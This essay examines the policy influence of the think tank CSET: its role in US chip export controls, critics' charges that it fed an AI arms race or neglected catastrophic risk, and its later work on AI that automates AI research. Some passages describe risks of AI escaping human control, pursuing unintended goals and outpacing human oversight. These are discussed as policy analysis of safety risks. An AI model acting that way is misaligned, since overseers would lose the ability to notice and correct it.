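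Davis finds another clue in Kevin Wolf's testimony to Congress after the controls took effect. Wolf, who had joined CSET in February 2022, explained that the Commerce Department had avoided one legal basis for the rules so that it would not have to ask for public comments first. Davis treats this as inside knowledge of the rule writers' motives. But Wolf had run export administration at the department from 2010 to 2017 and could have worked out the reason from the rules themselves.

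Experts outside CSET have used its chip research. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites the 2021 supply-chain report and a report by Hunt. These citations show that specialists found the work useful, but not that it changed a decision.

Helen Toner told ChinaTalk that when the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET asked officials how they would enforce them and whether they had the data to do so. CSET had also published an explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models. Toner said a government agency choosing terms for an influential policy document told CSET that the explainer had directly influenced its policy.

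The explainer is the clearest case of CSET influencing a decision, because the people who made the decision said it had influenced them. The case is a modest one, though, and the only public account of it comes from CSET's director, who did not name the agency. Much more was at stake in the export controls, but nobody has shown what officials would have done without CSET.

### The charge that CSET fed an arms race

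Davis thinks CSET's influence was large and harmful. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he wrote that the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. He accused think tanks aligned with effective altruism of using their access to the White House to treat AI as a new arms race. The access he describes is real, but his case that CSET directed the controls relies on the staff moves and the similarity between the rules and CSET's papers.

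In 2025 Davis added that the policy had failed to achieve its own aims. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that matched American rivals on several benchmarks and, by the company's account, had needed far less computing power. Davis argued that CSET's alumni had based the policy on computing power, and that the controls had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient algorithms. He also blamed the policy for the loss of an export market, China's retaliatory controls and higher tension between the two countries.

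There is little evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek's success. Davis himself describes the link as a "broad suspicion among onlookers", and any developer short of money or chips has a reason to save computing power. An efficient method also helps American companies, which can run it on more chips. In September 2025 Toner told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the American lead was about nine months, perhaps longer. Davis's argument about the costs is stronger, because they would exist even if the controls had slowed China down.

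Davis also acknowledges that CSET was divided. In December 2024, CSET analyst Jack Corrigan warned that federal agencies were focusing too heavily on models that need enormous computing power, which could leave the United States open to surprise from China. Davis dismisses this warning as a late hedge, though he notes that Corrigan had been arguing for investment in talent since 2021.

Transformer, an AI news outlet, spreads the blame more widely. It lists CSET, RAND and a group led by Eric Schmidt among several organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, but most of its article is about companies. Mark Zuckerberg was warning senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, before CSET existed, and defence contractors and AI developers later used the same argument to win contracts and resist regulation. The Trump administration then used talk of a race to justify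 selling more chips to China. Because the race argument could support opposite policies, it did not depend on CSET's research. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, is also its own main funder.

Sempere had raised a milder version of the worry in 2021. He thought CSET's work on immigration and chips was probably good, but noticed that both "still work within an adversarial framework" in which the United States is racing China. Even an argument for welcoming Chinese scientists can fit this framework if its main appeal is that they will help America win. Open Philanthropy had listed an arms race among the dangers that led it to fund CSET, so Sempere was judging the centre by a concern its funder shared.

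### The replies

CSET's defenders say that it often worked to calm fears of China. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China that had heard Toner testify in 2019 called for a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence. In Ben West's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, members debated whether their movement had encouraged this. A user called Dicentra recalled that CSET was known for being "very anti-escalatory towards China" and wrote that its early research had shown China was less advanced in AI than many people in Washington believed.

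Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that export controls were a central example of hawkishness and that everything he had read in their favour was about beating China. He also said he was grateful for Toner's attempts to dispel hawkish views. Dicentra conceded that the controls were a more ambiguous case, but had the impression that some of the people involved saw them as a way to hold China back without necessarily speeding up American AI.

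Another participant, Michael Dickens, checked the testimony behind the commission's report and found two statements from CSET. He skimmed them and thought neither was clearly for or against an arms race. Dicentra and Habryka relied mostly on memory and impressions, and Habryka asked readers to treat the rumours he passed on with caution. The exchange is better evidence of how divided the movement was than of what CSET intended.

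According to the summary of her interview with Wiblin, Toner thinks that the original case for controlling equipment was sound because it was a true chokepoint, but that officials then turned their attention to chips and carried out the equipment controls badly. She complained that there had been "very little agreement" on what the controls were for, because "China bad" was one of the few things that people in Washington could agree on. This position is convenient for CSET's director because it blames the part of the policy that CSET did not design. But the record supports her, since Khan had advised leaving most commercial chip sales alone nearly two years before the government restricted them.

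She also rejects the idea of a race because she doubts that AI has a finish line, so she prefers to speak of continuing competition. She thinks officials who assume that the winner takes everything will accept risks they should not.

One of Khan's arguments for controls was the danger of an arms race, which he feared China might start if it could make its own advanced chips. He expected China's dependence on imports to give democracies a way to prevent that. Davis believes that the attempt to keep China dependent is what drives the race. Which of them is right depends partly on whether Washington uses its leverage to get Beijing to show restraint. There was little sign of that by September 2025, when Toner said the two governments were "barely talking at all". In spring 2026, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that they were considering official talks on AI.

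## Whether working from data left out catastrophic risk

Some people who share Open Philanthropy's worry about AI accidents think CSET did too little about the worst of them. They have mostly said so in passing, and no critic seems to have argued the case at as much length as Davis attacked the export controls. By 2021, donors interested in AI safety were hearing that CSET worked mainly on near-term AI issues and hired mostly people from politics. That year, Sempere wrote that CSET could grow quickly because it did not specifically look for effective altruists. He thought the drawback was that its hires might not share the aims of longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is among the most important things people can do. He still expected CSET's work to be valuable.

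Jordan Schneider raised the matter when he interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk in 2025. He said CSET had written about export controls early but had never published an analysis like "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly surpasses people. He asked whether such changes were now likely enough to deserve some of CSET's time and money. Both he and Sempere questioned CSET's priorities, but neither accused it of denying or hiding catastrophic risk.

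### What past data can miss

A more general argument for the charge is that CSET's best-known work starts from records of things such as papers, contracts and machine sales. A disaster that has never happened leaves no record, so researchers who choose topics based on the available data will tend to study something else. Officials who rely on those researchers may then take the lack of data as a sign that there is no danger.

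Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument about AI policy in general in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They point out that some harms are much easier to measure than others. For example, developers can readily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse traits in ways that are harder to detect. Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row about 39 percent of the time.

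Casper and his co-authors were criticising people who wanted strong evidence before governments made major commitments on AI, rather than CSET, and they even cite one of CSET's studies. Their targets included Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed a bill on the risks of advanced models; Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz; and academics who favour some government action but want firmer evidence for the most far-reaching rules.

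Casper and colleagues want governments to collect the missing evidence. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban but is a reason to adopt a reporting rule, because the reports would provide some of that evidence.

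Two of the academics they criticise, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, hold that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is meaningless, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If they are right, CSET lost little by never publishing such an estimate. It could still have studied how a disaster might happen, which does not require a probability.

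### Accidents, forecasts and grants

CSET did some of that work early. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Toner explained to policymakers how AI systems fail. A system may encounter conditions unlike those it was trained for, pursue a badly specified goal, or work in ways its operators cannot properly oversee. Toner and Tim Rudner covered similar topics in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of short introductions. Both works deal with the risk itself, since the same kinds of failure could be catastrophic in a much more capable system. But they are basic guides that focus on near-term problems rather than human extinction.

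CSET also ran Foretell, a website where a crowd of volunteers forecast events. Forecasting suits unprecedented risks better than counting does, because forecasters can use judgement where there is no record. But the organisers can score only the forecasts whose outcomes they eventually see, so the method is most reliable for smaller events that might lead up to a disaster. In 2021, Sempere could not tell whether anyone would use Foretell's predictions to make real decisions. Through its Foundational Research Grants, CSET also paid outside scientists for technical work on AI with long-term implications for security. Such work can produce new evidence about how systems fail.

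### Counting research on AI safety

Other CSET projects measure how much attention AI safety receives. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 AI safety papers between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 percent over the period, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The average safety paper had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI paper.

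To count safety papers, CSET's staff read a sample of papers and labelled each one as safety research or not. The data team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels, and kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time. They used the rules to label a larger set of papers, trained a model on the results, and ran it on every English-language AI paper in CSET's corpus.

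ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job, in real conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on biased credit scoring as well as attempts to keep advanced AI under human control, so the share of technical AI research that deals with catastrophic risk is probably well below 2 percent. The definition leaves out most policy research, such as a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments. ETO warns that readers concerned with longer-term dangers may have a different body of work in mind.

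The trend since 2023 is harder to determine. ETO now lists 11,829 American safety papers for 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total. The earlier figures imply about 13,500 American papers for 2018 to 2023. Because the field is growing, moving the period forward by a year should have raised the number, so ETO has probably changed its method or its data.

A separate count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers three leading machine learning conferences. The share of accepted papers about safety rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, and the largest group of these safety papers was on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. These conferences represent only part of AI research, but the increase suggests that the 2 percent figure may be out of date.

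Counts like these can help people who worry about catastrophe, even though they don't show how likely one is. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* used an earlier version of ETO's count to argue that there was more talk about AI safety than hard data.

### Which risks government documents cover

CSET's AGORA (AI Governance and Regulatory Archive) collection contains laws, proposed laws, executive orders, standards and other documents about AI, most of them from the US federal government. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes CSET's pilot project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find out which risks these documents cover. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950. CSET says they had mapped more than 1,000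 by April 2026.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the results for 684 federal documents, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. They counted how many documents mention each of 24 risks and how many set out clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more. Some of their results were:

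| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 6% | 10 |
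| Dangers from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

Federal documents therefore mention the possibility that AI will escape human control much less often than they mention ordinary security problems. The figures are approximate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance. The count also gives a failed bill the same weight as a law, and it leaves out classified documents and most general laws that apply to AI.

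Hung and colleagues compared these counts with a late 2025 MIT survey of 272 experts on the same 24 risks. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue. Surveying experts is one way to study a danger that has no record, although Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to these probabilities too.

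### Toner's reply

Toner answered Schneider partly by conceding his point. Most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", and CSET had not done what she called "OMG AGI" work. But she thought the huge gap between the AI systems researchers could test and the future ones people feared had narrowed in two years, so researchers could now study existing systems and extrapolate. In her view, this made frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, suitable for CSET's evidence-based methods. She was hiring someone to work on it and hoped to do more.

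She did not promise a forecast like "AI 2027". Her best guess was that progress would stay "jagged", with AI excelling at some tasks and failing at others. Governments would then have more time to react, because the tasks AI could not do would slow everything else down. She also wanted CSET to consider that progress might be faster, and told Schneider that it was preparing a paper on AI that automates AI research.

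*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025 for AI developers, officials, academics and forecasters. Participants included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", and Kapoor, who expects slower change. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported that leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones. They wrote that more automation could make AI more dangerous because people would understand and oversee less of the research and have less time to notice and respond to new capabilities.

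The participants disagreed about how far this would go. In an "intelligence explosion", AI would do a growing share of the research, each improvement would speed up the next, and AI would end up far more capable than people. But improvements might instead become too hard to find, or new kinds of work might keep appearing that only people could do.

Tasks that AI cannot do might also hold back the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI made 80 percent of the work 100 times faster and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would take 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time. Research would then go less than five times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the gain could not exceed five times.

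Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the dispute. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one expert may see a basic limit and another a software problem that developers will soon fix. Tests exist for the simpler parts of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, but the workshop's organisers knew of none for generating ideas or setting strategy. Evidence of progress on the hardest tasks might appear only shortly before full automation. An intelligence explosion could therefore be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

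This report is CSET's most direct work on catastrophic risk. Its participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for it, but they differed widely on how likely it was. The report draws on expert discussion and published studies and makes little use of CSET's own datasets, which partly supports the argument that data can miss an unprecedented danger.

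Its main proposal, which resembles Casper's, is to get companies to disclose more about how they automate research and to protect whistleblowers. Some participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and Toner and her co-authors warned that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* later drew on CSET's findings to propose five kinds of information that companies should disclose.

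One indicator Toner and colleagues recommended is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to METR, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

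These figures support Toner's claim that researchers can extrapolate from existing systems. She and her co-authors thought a high degree of automation would probably require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, a little more than four doublings from 27 hours, so on the current trend models would reach that length in early 2028. Even then they would fail at such tasks half the time, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that are easy to check. A model's time horizon also does not show whether it would pursue goals its makers did not intend.

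Frontier AI is still only one of CSET's subjects. In a September 2026 CSET report, listed on the center's *CyberAI* page, Andrew Lohn argues that winning an AI race would not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit.

### The charge that the funders pushed an AI apocalypse

Politico made almost the opposite complaint in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy had built a network of staff and experts who were pressing Washington to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of its agenda. Critics told Politico that this focus would distract Congress from present harms, such as biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy.

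They also suspected that it would help big companies. Some people in the network wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the rules would burden those companies most and give smaller developers an advantage.

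Most of the article's evidence concerns two other organisations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, paid the salaries of fellows in key Senate offices and federal agencies. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and one of its researchers, Jeff Alstott, circulated a licensing plan among congressional staff.

Politico said much less about CSET. It reported that CSET depended on Open Philanthropy's money, that Horizon fellows worked there, and that its experts had testified about existential risk. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, had appeared beside Alstott at a Senate hearing on AI's long-term dangers. CSET's spokeswoman, Tessa Baker, said the center had complete freedom over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers also emphasised real-world harms.

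Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had earlier co-written CSET's studies of foreign scientists, said that the programme did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that fellows need not hold any particular worldview. Kendrea Beers, a Horizon junior fellow at CSET until October 2025, later contributed to CSET's work on these risks by helping to organise that year's workshop and write its report.

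The two charges can both be true, because Politico's charge is mainly about the network. Open Philanthropy could have promoted catastrophic risk through Horizon and RAND while CSET spent most of its time on other things. Levine said many of the groups Open Philanthropy funded did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. A few of CSET's leaders could also testify about extreme risks while most of their colleagues studied China, chips and the workforce. That work would disappoint both Raji and people who fear extinction, since most of it is about neither bias nor catastrophe.

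It is harder to show that concern about catastrophic risk drew attention away from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would act on AI only once before losing interest. RAND's spokesman said that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at the same time.

The counts by Hung and colleagues offer a partial test. Up to January 2026, federal documents mentioned privacy almost five times as often as AI pursuing its own goals, and discrimination more than twice as often. They mentioned dangerous capabilities and mass harm, which also worried Open Philanthropy, more often than discrimination but less often than privacy. Federal documents still covered present harms, but the counts cannot show how much more Congress would have done about them without the network.
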